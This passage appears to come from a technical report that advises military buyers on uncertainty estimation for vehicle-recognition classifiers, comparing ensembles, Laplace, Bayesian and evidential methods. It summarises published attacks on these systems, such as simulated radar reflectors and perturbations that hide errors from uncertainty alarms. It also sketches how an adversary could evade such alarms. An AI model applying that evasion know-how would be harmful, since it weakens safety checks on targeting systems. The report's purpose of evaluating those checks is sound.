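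The ensemble's advantage on unfamiliar images was small. The measure is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, where 50% is guessing. For images very unlike the training set, the ensemble raised this from 90.8% to 92.1%, and temperature scaling then cut it to 91.2%. For images that resembled the training classes, the ensemble raised it only from 78.0% to 78.8%. A new type of armoured vehicle is more like the second case, so an ensemble may give little extra warning of it.

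Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 survey still rates deep ensembles high for both calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs, and Monte Carlo dropout medium for both. These ratings rest largely on the 2019 tests by Ovadia and colleagues, so the survey does not independently confirm those tests' findings. It also cites work showing that results on ordinary test images overstate the benefit of ensembles unless researchers recalibrate all the methods first. The Vision Transformer results support that caution.

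### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble can save memory by sharing weights, or save time by sharing computation. BatchEnsemble shares weights. Each layer has one common weight matrix W, and member i uses

W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies matching entries, and r_i and s_i are short lists of scaling factors that belong to that member. As *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) explains, a layer with p inputs and q outputs needs only p + q extra values per member, or p + 2q if each member has its own bias terms. For 512 inputs and 512 outputs, that means 1,024 extra values without biases, compared with 262,144 for another full matrix.

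BatchEnsemble processes a batch with one copy of the image per member, which papers often describe as a single forward pass. The members scale the values differently from the first layer on, so the device does almost as much arithmetic as it would for separate networks and holds as many activations. A GPU with idle capacity may finish the batch quickly, but a microcontroller that executes instructions in sequence saves little or no time by batching.

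Zamyatin and colleagues also found almost no disagreement between BatchEnsemble's members, and on a small digit classifier the members' weights were almost the same. The original BatchEnsemble paper reported better results, using larger networks and training them for longer. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to network size and point out that the original tests did not measure disagreement. Whether larger networks would produce useful disagreement is still an open question.

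*Tiny Deep Ensemble* (Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori, 2024), from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives each ensemble member its own normalisation layers, which rescale and shift the values passed between other layers, and shares the remaining weights among all members. In ResNet-32, a small image classifier, the normalisation layers contain only about 1% of the parameters. An engineer can start from a trained network, freeze its main weights and train only new normalisation layers.

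Ahmed and colleagues claim that this design cuts memory and latency by a factor of up to about M compared with a deep ensemble of M members. The memory saving is plausible for stored weights. After the first normalisation layer, each member's values differ, so every later layer must process all M sets. The latency saving therefore needs hardware that can process the members as a batch without slowing down. Without batching, the design takes M passes. The published figures are relative to one network and include no timings from a named device, so a buyer would have to measure the saving.

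The quality is also less certain than the paper's summary suggests. With five members, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.03 to 0.38 percentage points for all five network designs. On ten standard regression tests, Ahmed and colleagues had a lower average error than a deep ensemble on six but worse probability estimates on all ten, which they attribute to having optimised for the error. They also report a larger relative rise in entropy on unfamiliar images than with a deep ensemble. However, a relative rise can be large simply because the starting value was tiny, and it does not show what share of unfamiliar images an alarm would catch.

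Training each ensemble member on differently altered images raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 68.6% to 72.5% in a task that involved labelling every pixel of a photograph. This is a sensible addition to any ensemble whose members share weights, since little else makes them differ.

Lafage and colleagues compared several other lightweight designs on MUAD, a set of driving scenes in which the network labels every pixel. Packed-Ensembles split one network's channels into groups, forming several narrow networks that run side by side. MIMO (multi-input multi-output) trains one network to classify several images at once, then gives it the same image in every input slot at inference. Masksembles work like dropout but use a few fixed patterns of switched-off units, since random patterns are difficult to compile for an embedded chip. All the ensembles had four members, and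 Monte Carlo dropout used ten passes.

| Method | Region overlap | Pixels kept at a 5% error limit | Unfamiliar pixel ranked as more uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 71.6% | 96.8% | 81.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 68.8% | 94.3% | 83.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 74.9% | 98.5% | 84.0% |
| Packed-Ensembles | 71.9% | 97.0% | 82.6% |
| MIMO | 71.0% | 95.8% | 80.1% |
| Masksembles | 67.6% | 95.0% | 83.3% |
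| BatchEnsemble | 64.9% | 92.8% | 83.4% |

Packed-Ensembles used a quarter of the deep ensemble's weights, about as many as one plain network, and did slightly better than that network on all three measures. But on ImageNet they were less accurate than one network, at 79.2% against 80.7%. Lafage and colleagues suspect that the narrow networks in the MUAD test had too few weights, and suggest making them wider, which would add back some of the weights saved. An embedded network already cut to the minimum has even less capacity to divide among ensemble members.

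Branching designs share computation through common early layers. This saves more time than memory because the last layers often hold most of the weights. In ResNet-32, the last two convolutional layers and the classifier hold about 75% of the weights, according to Ahmed and colleagues. Five copies of those layers plus one copy of the rest take about as much memory as four full networks.

An early-exit ensemble puts small classifiers after several layers of one network and averages their answers in a single pass. The early classifiers use less refined features and tend to be less accurate, and an error in the shared layers affects every later classifier. The single pass may not save time either. Lamaakal and colleagues found that a design with heads partway through the network ran more slowly on their microcontroller than separate networks did. Gillis and Trappenberg rate branching networks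 low to medium for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they had few direct tests and inferred the rating from the design.

### Shared errors and the missing guarantee

Neither deep ensembles nor Monte Carlo dropout comes with a checkable guarantee. No theorem ensures that an average confidence of 0.9 means 90% accuracy on the next images, or that a mutual information below some value limits the error rate. Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian theory does not provide such a guarantee, because dropout only approximates the range of weights that the data allow. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that dropout's random networks all stay close to one solution, which tends to make the uncertainty estimates too low far from the training data. Adding conformal prediction provides a guarantee, but it comes from the calibration set, not the number of networks.

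Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence than it seems. If five networks each misclassified 10% of images, all five would be wrong on one image in 100,000 if their errors were independent, but on one in ten if they all made the same errors. Networks with the same design and training images are likely to share many errors, because random starting weights add no information about the vehicles. In Zamyatin and colleagues' test on heavily corrupted images, averaging four networks raised accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points over one network, so most of the errors remained.

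In most of the MSTAR radar images, the ground around a vehicle was enough to identify its class. Every member of an ensemble trained on those images could learn that shortcut, since it lowers the training loss. If an enemy vehicle then appears on ground that the training set associates with another type, the members may all give the same wrong label. Mutual information would then be close to zero, so the alarm would not go off.

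How a supplier trains the ensemble members can make this problem better or worse. Lafage and colleagues repeated the whole training process for each ImageNet network, including the initial training on a larger photograph collection. A project that adapts all its members from one public network avoids most of that training but gives them a common starting point, which probably reduces their disagreement. Training members on data from different sensors or sites would address their shared gaps more directly, if such data exist.

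Defenders of ensembles can argue that a confidence score can be useful without being a correct probability. If every score is 0.2 too high, the images are still ranked in the same order, and an operator can still send the least certain ones to an analyst. Lafage and colleagues' ImageNet results support this. When they set aside the 20% of images with the lowest confidence, the ensemble's error rate fell from 17.8% on all images to 8.5% on the rest. With a 5% error limit, the ensemble could keep 67.6% of the images.

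The plain network could do most of this on its own. Its error rate fell from 19.3% to 9.8% when it set aside the same share of images, and it could keep 64.2% of the images at the 5% limit. The ensemble handled about 34 more images per thousand without an analyst, but needed three times the computation. In the driving scenes, Monte Carlo dropout ranked errors worse than the plain network, even with ten passes. An engineer should run the same comparison on labelled images from the mission's own sensor before committing time or memory to either method.

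## Adding uncertainty to a network that cannot be retrained

Many buyers receive a classifier as a finished file. The supplier may keep the training code, or the armed force may already have approved the weights, and retraining would mean repeating the approval tests. Post-hoc methods suit this case because they leave the weights unchanged and calculate an uncertainty estimate from what the network already computes. Monte Carlo dropout can also run on a finished network, but Zamyatin and colleagues found no gain in detecting unfamiliar images when they switched dropout on only at test time.

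The choice of method depends first on what the supplier provides. Temperature scaling needs only the class scores (logits), while last-layer Laplace and distance scores need the features that enter the last layer. A compiled network does not output these features unless the engineer specifies them as an output before compilation.

| Method | Access to the network | Data | Values to store for 512 features and 10 classes | Result |
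|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Class scores | Labelled images kept out of training | 1 | Confidence closer to accuracy on familiar images |
| Last-layer Laplace | Features and last-layer weights | Training images | About 262,000, if factored | Confidence that falls when features are unusual |
| Distance or density score | Features | Training images with labels | About 267,000, with one shared covariance | Warning signal |

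Conformal thresholds, which are post-hoc too, need only class scores and labelled images.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all class scores by one number, T, before softmax:

p(class j) = exp(o_j / T) / Σ_i exp(o_i / T)

The engineer tries different values of T on held-out labelled images and keeps the one with the lowest average penalty, −ln p(true class). With T = 2, the scores of 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier tank example become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "tank" falls from 0.844 to 0.629. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. The only extra work for the device is one division per class. If the supplier provides softmax probabilities but no scores, the engineer can use the logarithms of the probabilities instead. These differ from the scores by the same constant for every class, which doesn't affect the softmax output.

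Temperature scaling is limited because it applies the same T to every image, whether it shows a familiar tank or a bulldozer. In ImageNet tests by Lafage and colleagues, it made a single network slightly worse at ranking unfamiliar images as more uncertain than familiar ones. The chance of a correct ranking fell from 90.8% to 90.4% for unfamiliar images very unlike the training set, and from 78.0% to 77.7% for those similar to it. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a calibrated network can still be confidently wrong when conditions change, so a T fitted on summer images may be wrong in snow.

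### The last-layer Laplace approximation

The last-layer Laplace approximation in effect gives each image its own temperature. Many sets of last-layer weights would fit the training images almost as well as the delivered set. The more their scores for a new image would vary, the more the method lowers the network's confidence. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) analyses the effect of applying the approximation to the last layer alone. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) compares variants of the approximation and introduces a software library for adding them to trained networks.

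The derivation is simplest for two classes, "tank" and "not tank". The network turns an image into a list of features φ, and the last layer multiplies them by its weights w to give one score, o = wᵀφ. Training looks for the weights that minimise the loss

L(w) = −Σ_n ln p(correct label of image n) + ‖w‖² / (2γ²)

The second term keeps the weights small. In Bayesian terms, it amounts to assuming before training that each weight comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance γ², called the prior variance. The probability of a set of weights given the training data is then proportional to exp(−L(w)). At the fitted weights w* the slope of the loss is zero, so close to them

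L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where H is the matrix of the loss's curvature. The exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, so the plausible weights form a Gaussian centred on w* with covariance C = H⁻¹. Where the loss rises steeply the data pin a weight down, and where it is flat the weight could have been quite different. For the last layer,

H = Σ_n p_n (1 − p_n) φ_n φ_nᵀ + I / γ²

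where p_n is the network's tank probability for training image n and I is the identity matrix. The score of a new image then has mean o = w*ᵀφ and variance v = φᵀCφ. Averaging the tank probability over that spread has no exact formula, but a close approximation divides the score by a square root:

p(tank) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−o / √(1 + πv/8)))

With no variance, a score of 4 gives a probability of 0.98. With v = 20, the square root is 2.98, so the score shrinks to 1.34 and the probability drops to about 0.79.

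A network with two features shows where such a variance comes from. Suppose 1,000 training images have a value of 1 on feature A, and the network gives each a tank probability of 0.89. Each image then adds about 0.1 to the curvature for A's weight. Every training image has a value of 0 on feature B. With γ² = 1, the curvature is about 101 for A's weight and 1 for B's, so their variances are about 0.01 and 1. A new image with a value of 2 on A scores about 4, with v = 0.04, and its confidence stays at 0.98. If another image has 2 on A and 4.5 on B, its score is still about 4 because training left B's weight at zero, but v rises to about 20 and the confidence falls to 0.79.

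Nearly all of that variance comes from γ², which the engineer can change after training. With γ² = 0.1, the second image would keep a confidence of 0.95. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that raising γ² lowers confidence, but warned that a high value also makes the network underconfident on familiar images. Tuning γ² on familiar images alone does not determine how far confidence should fall on unfamiliar ones, so they added random noise images to the tuning set. Pictures of vehicles outside the class list would be more realistic for a military buyer, provided the final test uses different vehicles.

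With more than two classes, Daxberger and colleagues divide each class score by √(1 + πv/8), where v is that score's variance, and then apply softmax. If all three scores in the tank example have a variance of 20, the confidence in "tank" falls from 0.844 to 0.53. Unequal variances can change the chosen label. For example, a tank score of 4 with v = 20 becomes 1.34, while a carrier score of 3.5 with v = 2 becomes 2.62, which puts carrier ahead of tank. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the label stays the same, but only for two classes. A buyer whose approval depends on the labels should keep the original label and report its corrected probability.

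The correction also limits confidence far from the training data. Multiplying all the features by ten raises the score from 4 to 40 and the plain network's confidence almost to 1. It also raises v from 20 to 2,000, so the corrected confidence is only 0.81 and barely changes if the features grow further. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that, for two-class networks built from the most common components, correcting the last layer alone is enough to produce such a limit. The limit addresses the theoretical problem of arbitrarily high confidence, but an enemy vehicle in an ordinary image is rarely that far from the training data.

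### Memory, running time and missing training data

A last layer with 512 features and 10 classes has 5,120 weights. Their full covariance matrix has about 26 million entries (5,120²), which take 105 MB at 32 bits each. Kronecker factoring replaces it with a 512 × 512 matrix for the features and a 10 × 10 matrix for the classes. Multiplying an entry of one by an entry of the other approximates an entry of the full matrix. Together, the two matrices have about 0.26 million entries and take 1 MB.

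Factoring the matrix assumes that the features are statistically independent of the errors in the class scores, which is only roughly true. Daxberger and colleagues measured the effect on a small network, treating every weight as uncertain. The chance of ranking an unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a familiar one was 87.6% with the full matrix and 83.6% with the factored one. They still recommend factoring as the default because it needs far fewer computing resources.

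A Jetson module has room for 1 MB, but the microcontroller that Lamaakal and colleagues tested had only 68 KB of storage left after their image classifier was loaded. Storing one variance per weight and ignoring correlations would take 20 KB, but Daxberger and colleagues advise against it because it performed much worse. A network with only 64 last-layer features would need 17 KB for the factored version.

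The device still makes only one forward pass. Calculating the variance from the factored matrices takes about 262,000 extra multiplications, few compared with the earlier layers of most image classifiers. Daxberger and colleagues found prediction time essentially unchanged. Kristiadi and colleagues used 100 random draws instead of the formula when there were more than two classes. Their method took 1.7 seconds on a set of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 1.2 seconds for the plain network. Treating all layers as uncertain took 100 to 151 seconds. Neither group timed the method on an embedded board.

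Fitting the approximation takes one pass over the training images, which a supplier may not want to release. The supplier can run that pass itself and deliver only the two small matrices. If the buyer uses its own images instead, v measures how unusual an input is compared with those images, and the buyer has to rescale the curvature. With 1,000 images instead of 50,000, the data part of H is about fifty times too small, which makes v too large.

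### Calibration improves more than detection

Daxberger and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on unfamiliar images from three other datasets. Last-layer Laplace lowered the network's average confidence on the unfamiliar images from 76.1% to 69.0%. But it also lowered confidence on familiar images, so the chance of ranking an unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a familiar one rose only from 92.1% to 92.2%. An alarm with its threshold reset for the corrected confidence would therefore catch about as many unfamiliar images as before. On the same measure, an ensemble of five networks reached 94.0%.

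Kristiadi and colleagues also found small gains in their tests. When a CIFAR-10 network was shown house numbers, last-layer Laplace raised the share ranked correctly from 95.8% to 96.4%, while temperature scaling alone reached 96.1%. Last-layer Laplace also failed one of their tests on inputs far from the training data. A network trained on handwritten digits was still 99.9% confident when given random noise scaled up 2,000 times, and it ranked the noise correctly only 9.6% of the time, far worse than guessing. The version that treats all layers as uncertain ranked it correctly 97.3% of the time. On the other three training sets, last-layer Laplace detected almost all the noise.

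The evidence on calibration is better, and some of it comes from overhead imagery. Daxberger and colleagues tested a classifier with 62 building and land-use classes on satellite images from regions and years absent from its training set. Last-layer Laplace made it much better calibrated than the plain network and about as well calibrated as temperature scaling or an ensemble. However, they used 10,000 random draws of the class scores per image instead of the square-root formula. That requires 620,000 exponentials per image. The formula takes less computation, but an engineer would have to check that it calibrates as well.

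Recent work supports the same division. Gillis and Trappenberg rate last-layer Laplace medium for calibration and low for detecting unfamiliar inputs, where low means near or below plain softmax confidence. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) uses a Laplace approximation for already trained classifiers of electricity faults because variational inference would have required retraining and typically twice as many parameters. *CLAPS* (2025), which combines last-layer Laplace with conformal prediction for numerical outputs, notes that the shape of the weight distribution depends on how the engineer approximates the curvature.

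The closest evidence on how quantisation affects last-layer Laplace comes from variational Bayesian networks. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) describes earlier work that converted such networks to INT8 on Intel server processors. The conversion left the quality of the uncertainty estimates essentially unchanged on a medical image task. Last-layer Laplace could be more sensitive, because rounding shifts the features slightly in directions absent from the training data, where the variance is largest. An engineer can avoid much of this mismatch by fitting the matrices on features from the compiled INT8 network and keeping the matrices in floating point.

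### Distance and density scores

To set up a distance score, the engineer calculates the average features m_c of each class and the covariance S of the features around those averages. For a new image, the device computes

d_c² = (φ − m_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ − m_c)

for every class and reports the smallest value. A density score fits a Gaussian to each class and reports how likely the features are under the mixture. With one shared covariance, either score takes about 1.1 MB for 512 features and 10 classes. Separate covariances for each class take 10.5 MB. The engineer should set the alarm threshold on held-out images, since a network usually fits its training images more tightly than new ones.

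Distance scores can catch cases that the Laplace variance misses. Suppose tank images cluster around (4, 0) on two features and carriers around (0, 4), each with a spread of 0.5. A new vehicle has feature values (2, 2). Softmax may split its probability evenly, as it would for a blurred image. The Laplace variance is low because both features were strongly active in the training images. Yet the vehicle is 5.7 spreads from either centre, so a distance score flags it. A badly blurred tank might also have these values, so the operator cannot tell from the flag alone whether to take another look or call an analyst.

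A distance is only a warning signal, so the engineer still needs temperature scaling or another method to produce the confidence figure. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, one of the methods in the survey by Gillis and Trappenberg, uses both kinds of output, measuring epistemic uncertainty by feature density and aleatoric uncertainty by softmax entropy. The survey gives this method and two related methods the same high rating as deep ensembles for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and they need only one forward pass. But these methods shape the features during training, so a buyer who adds a density score to an ordinary finished network cannot assume the same performance.

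### Unfamiliar objects with familiar features

None of the scores above can distinguish a new object from a familiar one if both produce the same features. If a self-propelled gun and a tank give the same φ, they also get the same class scores, v and distance from every class centre. In the two-feature example, the network would label a gun with 2 on feature A and 0 on feature B as a tank, with 0.98 confidence and a variance of 0.04. Neither a larger γ² nor a full covariance matrix could separate the two vehicles.

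Training can cause this overlap even when the vehicle isn't disguised. A network trained only to separate tanks from carriers and trucks can ignore barrel length, so its features for a gun with tracks and a turret may resemble those for a tank. Camouflage or a decoy could bring the features even closer. Shaya's radar classifier often named the right vehicle from the surrounding ground alone, so a decoy on familiar ground might be enough to cause the overlap in a network like that. Last-layer Laplace ignores uncertainty in the features, which Gillis and Trappenberg describe as one of its main weaknesses.

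In practice, the overlap may be only partial. Two objects can get the same label and still differ in some of their 512 features, and a distance score can reflect that difference. The buyer can test this by running images of disguised and unlisted vehicles through the frozen network and comparing their distance scores with those of the familiar classes. If the two sets of scores largely coincide, no threshold will reliably separate them.

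Distance-preserving training tries to prevent the overlap. It aims to keep images that differ at the input apart in the features:

a ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ b ‖x − x′‖

where a and b are positive constants. A common technique, spectral normalisation, caps how far each layer can stretch a difference. In networks whose blocks add a correction to their input, a cap below one also prevents a block from cancelling the difference completely. The protection can still be weak. If each correction can cancel up to half of a difference, eight blocks guarantee that only 0.4% of it survives, although real networks may preserve far more.

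Gillis and Trappenberg report that SNGP, which combines spectral normalisation with a distance-aware last layer, matches the calibration and detection of a deep ensemble with close to the computation of a single pass. They also cite work showing that the reliability of such methods depends on network design and training choices. The larger drawback for this buyer is that the supplier has to retrain the network, so a requirement for distance-preserving features belongs in the contract before training starts. Even then, the features preserve differences between images, not between vehicles. If good camouflage makes an image resemble one of a tank, the features of the two images may be close together.

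The earlier layers of a frozen network may still carry details that the last layer has lost, and the engineer can use these layers to estimate uncertainty. *SNAP-UQ* (2025), a design for microcontrollers, attaches small predictors to intermediate layers and measures how far the layers' actual values differ from the predicted ones. It stores the predictors' weights in INT8, replaces exponentials with a lookup table and needs one forward pass. The predictors need training, and the compiled network has to make the intermediate values available. This can prevent the compiler from merging layers and so slow the classifier.

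The buyer can also train a second, small network while leaving the first one's weights fixed. The second network would help most if it learned from different images or a different sensor, such as an infrared camera that responds to engine heat. It needs another forward pass, its own memory and its own approval.

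## Networks trained to report their own uncertainty

A buyer who can still decide how the supplier trains the network has two more families of methods available. A variational Bayesian network learns a range of values for each weight. An evidential network learns to output how much support there is for each class, and the software uses this to calculate both a probability and an uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg mention add-on models that give a finished network evidential outputs, but the standard evidential network needs training from the start.

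### Weights as distributions

The last-layer Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the last layer's weights after training, whereas a variational Bayesian network learns Gaussians over its weights during training, usually in every layer. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, a widely used training algorithm that gives each weight a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.

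Training looks for a distribution q(w) over the weights that is as close as possible to p(w | D), the distribution that Bayes' rule gives once the training data D are known. The exact p(w | D) is out of reach for a large network. Training therefore minimises a quantity that differs from the gap between the two distributions only by a constant:

F = E_q[−ln p(D | w)] + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The first term is the usual training loss on the labels, averaged over weights drawn from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much q differs from the prior p(w), the distribution assumed before training.

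For one weight whose prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the second term is −ln σ + (σ² + μ²)/2 − ½. Narrowing σ from 1 to 0.1 with μ at 0 raises this term from 0 to 1.8, so it lowers the total loss only if it improves the fit to the labels by more than 1.8. As with feature B in the Laplace example, a weight for a feature absent from the training images keeps its prior standard deviation of 1, so the class scores for a new vehicle with that feature vary widely from draw to draw. The first term also grows with the number of training images, so more data narrows the distributions of the weights that affect the fit. Epistemic uncertainty should behave this way, staying high for unfamiliar features and shrinking with more data.

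At run time the device draws a value for every weight, makes a forward pass, and repeats this T times. It then averages the outputs and calculates mutual information as for an ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the method doubles the number of values to learn. These would probably not fit on the microcontroller that Lamaakal and colleagues tested. They fit on a Jetson module, but a detector with 2.7 million weights needs 2.7 million new random numbers for each pass.

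An engineer can avoid this by sampling, say, five sets of weights in the laboratory and compiling each as a fixed network with its own INT8 scales. The device then uses as much time and memory as a deep ensemble of five would, and the only saving is in training.

That saving has to make up for weaker uncertainty estimates. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, Bayesian networks have consistently done worse than deep ensembles in benchmark tests. The usual approximations, like dropout, stay close to a single solution. Ovadia and colleagues' test on distorted digits was an exception to the benchmark results, but digits are very different from radar images of vehicles.

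### A radar alarm for altered vehicles

In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024), Ye, Kannan and colleagues at the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory tested variational networks against a countermeasure in which an enemy attaches a few reflecting objects to a vehicle so that its radar image misleads the classifier. They used MSTAR images of ten army vehicle types, 2,747 for training and 2,425 for testing, and cut random patches from the training images to make 27,000.

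The three networks were AConvNet, which its designers built for MSTAR, a larger version called LConvNet, and AlexNet, an older general-purpose image classifier. The reflectors were simulated changes to the images, and nobody mounted them on real vehicles. Accuracy fell as follows:

| Simulated reflectors per vehicle | AConvNet | AlexNet | LConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
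| One | 47.7% | 41.7% | 37.8% |
| Two | 15.5% | 22.2% | 15.6% |
| Three | 8.0% | 17.1% | 12.8% |

With ten classes, guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so three reflectors left the classifiers close to useless.

The alarm goes off when the mutual information between passes exceeds a threshold. Ye and colleagues do not state how many passes they used, and a buyer would need that number to estimate the running time. They tested each network on 500 clean and 500 altered images for each number of reflectors, nine tests in all. When they allowed false alarms on 10% of clean images, the alarm caught 66% to 86% of the altered ones. When they allowed 20%, it caught 81% to 92%.

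Ye and colleagues set each threshold using 50 clean images and 50 altered by the same kind of attack. An army would rarely have examples of the enemy's reflectors, but using altered images probably gave the method only a small unfair advantage. They chose the threshold that caught the most altered images within the false-alarm limit. Lowering a threshold can only flag more images, so this procedure leads to the lowest threshold that the clean images allow. Clean images alone would give nearly the same value, although the buyer could not use them to estimate what share of altered vehicles the alarm will catch.

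The small number of clean images matters more. If five of 50 exceed the threshold, the false-alarm rate on further images of the same kind could plausibly be between 5% and 22%. It could be higher over new terrain, because MSTAR classifiers depend heavily on the ground around the vehicle and unfamiliar ground may cause disagreement.

Even if the actual false-alarm rate is 10%, most alarms will be false when altered vehicles are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 vehicles carry reflectors and the alarm catches eight of them. It will also go off for 99 of the 990 ordinary vehicles, so only about one alarm in 13 will be real.

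The study includes no deep ensemble, dropout network or plain softmax confidence for comparison. It is therefore evidence that disagreement can expose this countermeasure, but not that Bayesian training exposes it better than a method that needs less computation.

Ye and colleagues also produced maps for the analyst that highlight the pixels that most influence the label. The maps marked 69% to 94% of the reflectors when 100 of the 7,744 pixels were highlighted, and 24% to 74% when only 10 were. Each map needs a backward pass through the network for every draw of the weights. Software compiled for inference normally omits the backward pass, so the maps suit a ground station better than a drone.

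### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

At the 10% setting, 14% to 34% of the altered images got past the alarm, although the reflectors were meant only to change the label. An enemy who knows about the alarm and can train a similar network on public data could look for reflectors that also keep the disagreement low. This extra requirement rules out some designs and probably makes the attack harder, but the measured detection rates don't apply to such an enemy.

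An attack can damage a classifier's uncertainty estimates without changing the predicted labels, so an accuracy test would not detect it. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) describes small changes to ImageNet photographs that lower the confidence of correct predictions and raise that of wrong ones. Under the strongest attack tested, about 20% of an EfficientNet classifier's most confident predictions were wrong. A rule that accepts confident predictions and sends the rest to an analyst would then accept many of the errors.

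*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) defines the attacker's goal more broadly as a wrong uncertainty estimate, whether or not the label is right. It concentrates on attacks that lower the estimate, which matter most for misclassified and unfamiliar inputs because they hide a problem. An enemy could also benefit from raising the uncertainty for many ordinary vehicles, which would flood the analysts with alarms until they raised the threshold or stopped checking them.

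*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) reports that most of this work concerns single networks with fixed weights, and that the only exception its team knew of was their own earlier work. It also describes two defences from the literature. One trains the network on images altered to make its confidence as wrong as possible, and the other adjusts the confidence scores afterwards. Ye and colleagues did not test any reflectors designed to defeat a Bayesian radar alarm, so how well such an alarm would withstand them is unknown.

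A buyer can ask for a test in which the designers of the altered images know both the network and the alarm. The result should be the share of these images that get a wrong label and raise no alarm. Separate figures for accuracy and detection do not give this share, because the network may have labeled most of the undetected images correctly or most of them incorrectly. The buyer should also plan how to handle correct alarms, because a flagged tank remains unidentified until an analyst or another sensor examines it, and the enemy may have wanted only to keep it unidentified.

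### How an evidential network works

An evidential network makes one forward pass and uses no random sampling. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) replaces the softmax step with one that outputs a non-negative number e_k, called evidence, for each class k. Kaplan worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, but the paper's main examples are images of handwritten digits.

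Adding 1 to each class's evidence gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. If K is the number of classes and S is the sum of the parameters, then

p_k = (e_k + 1) / S

uncertainty = K / S

For the earlier tank, carrier and truck classifier, K is 3. Evidence of (9, 0, 0) gives parameters of (10, 1, 1), so S is 12, the tank probability is 10/12 = 0.83 and the uncertainty is 3/12 = 0.25. Other cases show how the two numbers separate:

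| Evidence for tank, carrier, truck | Highest probability | Uncertainty K/S | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (90, 0, 0) | 0.98 | 0.03 | Familiar tank |
| (9, 0, 0) | 0.83 | 0.25 | Probably a tank, on weaker support |
| (30, 30, 0) | 0.49 | 0.05 | Blurred image of a familiar type |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 1 | Nothing familiar |

Softmax discards the total evidence. The uncertainty also depends on the number of classes. With ten classes instead of three, evidence of 9 for one class gives an uncertainty of 0.53, so a threshold set for one number of classes does not carry over to another.

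The training loss for one image has three parts:

loss = Σ (y_k − p_k)² + Σ p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1) + λ × KL

Here y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The first part penalises wrong probabilities, and the second penalises the spread of the Dirichlet distribution. The third, called the regulariser, penalises evidence for the wrong classes by measuring how far the distribution is from one with no evidence. Sensoy and colleagues increase its weight λ from 0 to 1 over the first ten rounds of training so that the network does not settle early on zero evidence for every class.

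Sensoy and colleagues gradually rotated a handwritten "1". Between 60 and 100 degrees, a softmax network labelled it "2" with high confidence. The evidential network's class probabilities fell sharply after about 50 degrees, and its uncertainty rose. Sensoy and colleagues also report that the evidential network detected unfamiliar inputs better than the Bayesian networks of the time and was more resistant to deliberately altered images.

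### The dispute over what the evidence measures

The loss formula suggests a problem, because training pushes up the evidence for an image's true class regardless of how many similar images the training set contains. For a training image of a tank, evidence of (9, 0, 0) gives a loss of 0.064, while evidence of (90, 0, 0) gives 0.001. The regulariser adds nothing in either case because it leaves out evidence for the true class.

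*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) explains why a network cannot learn from labels how much it doesn't know, which is its epistemic uncertainty. Repeated labels show how often a certain kind of image contains a tank, so a suitable loss can train the network towards the right probability. No label records the right amount of epistemic uncertainty, because that depends on the learner and its data. A loss averaged over a distribution of probabilities is also lowest when the distribution shrinks to a point, which expresses no epistemic uncertainty.

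Suppose 70% of the images with a certain blur show tanks and the rest show carriers. Before the regulariser is added, a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (7, 3) has an expected loss of 0.458, and one with (700, 300) has 0.420. The second has the lower loss even if the 70% comes from only ten images. Bengs and colleagues conclude that the loss encourages a network to report unjustified certainty.

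A regulariser stops the collapse, but its weight then sets the amount of uncertainty. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derived the result for several popular versions of the method. If q_k is the true probability of class k for an image, the best possible parameter for that class is

1 + q_k / λ

The sum S is then K + 1/λ for every image of the kind seen in training, regardless of the number of training images. With three classes and λ = 0.1, the reported uncertainty is 3/13, or 0.23. With λ = 0.01, it is 3/103, or 0.03.

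Experiments gave the same result. As Shen and colleagues enlarged the training set, accuracy on test images rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. The reported aleatoric uncertainty also varied with λ, even though the noise in the images stayed the same. So a buyer who pays for thousands of extra training images of a rare vehicle cannot use a fall in K/S as proof that the network has learned it.

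The formula does not cover Sensoy and colleagues' loss. Shen and colleagues analysed a version of that loss that penalises all evidence, including evidence for the true class. They found that it also has a fixed target, but found no simple expression for it. They also say that the proofs by Bengs and colleagues contain an error, but they reach a similar conclusion by a different derivation, so the objection does not depend on those proofs.

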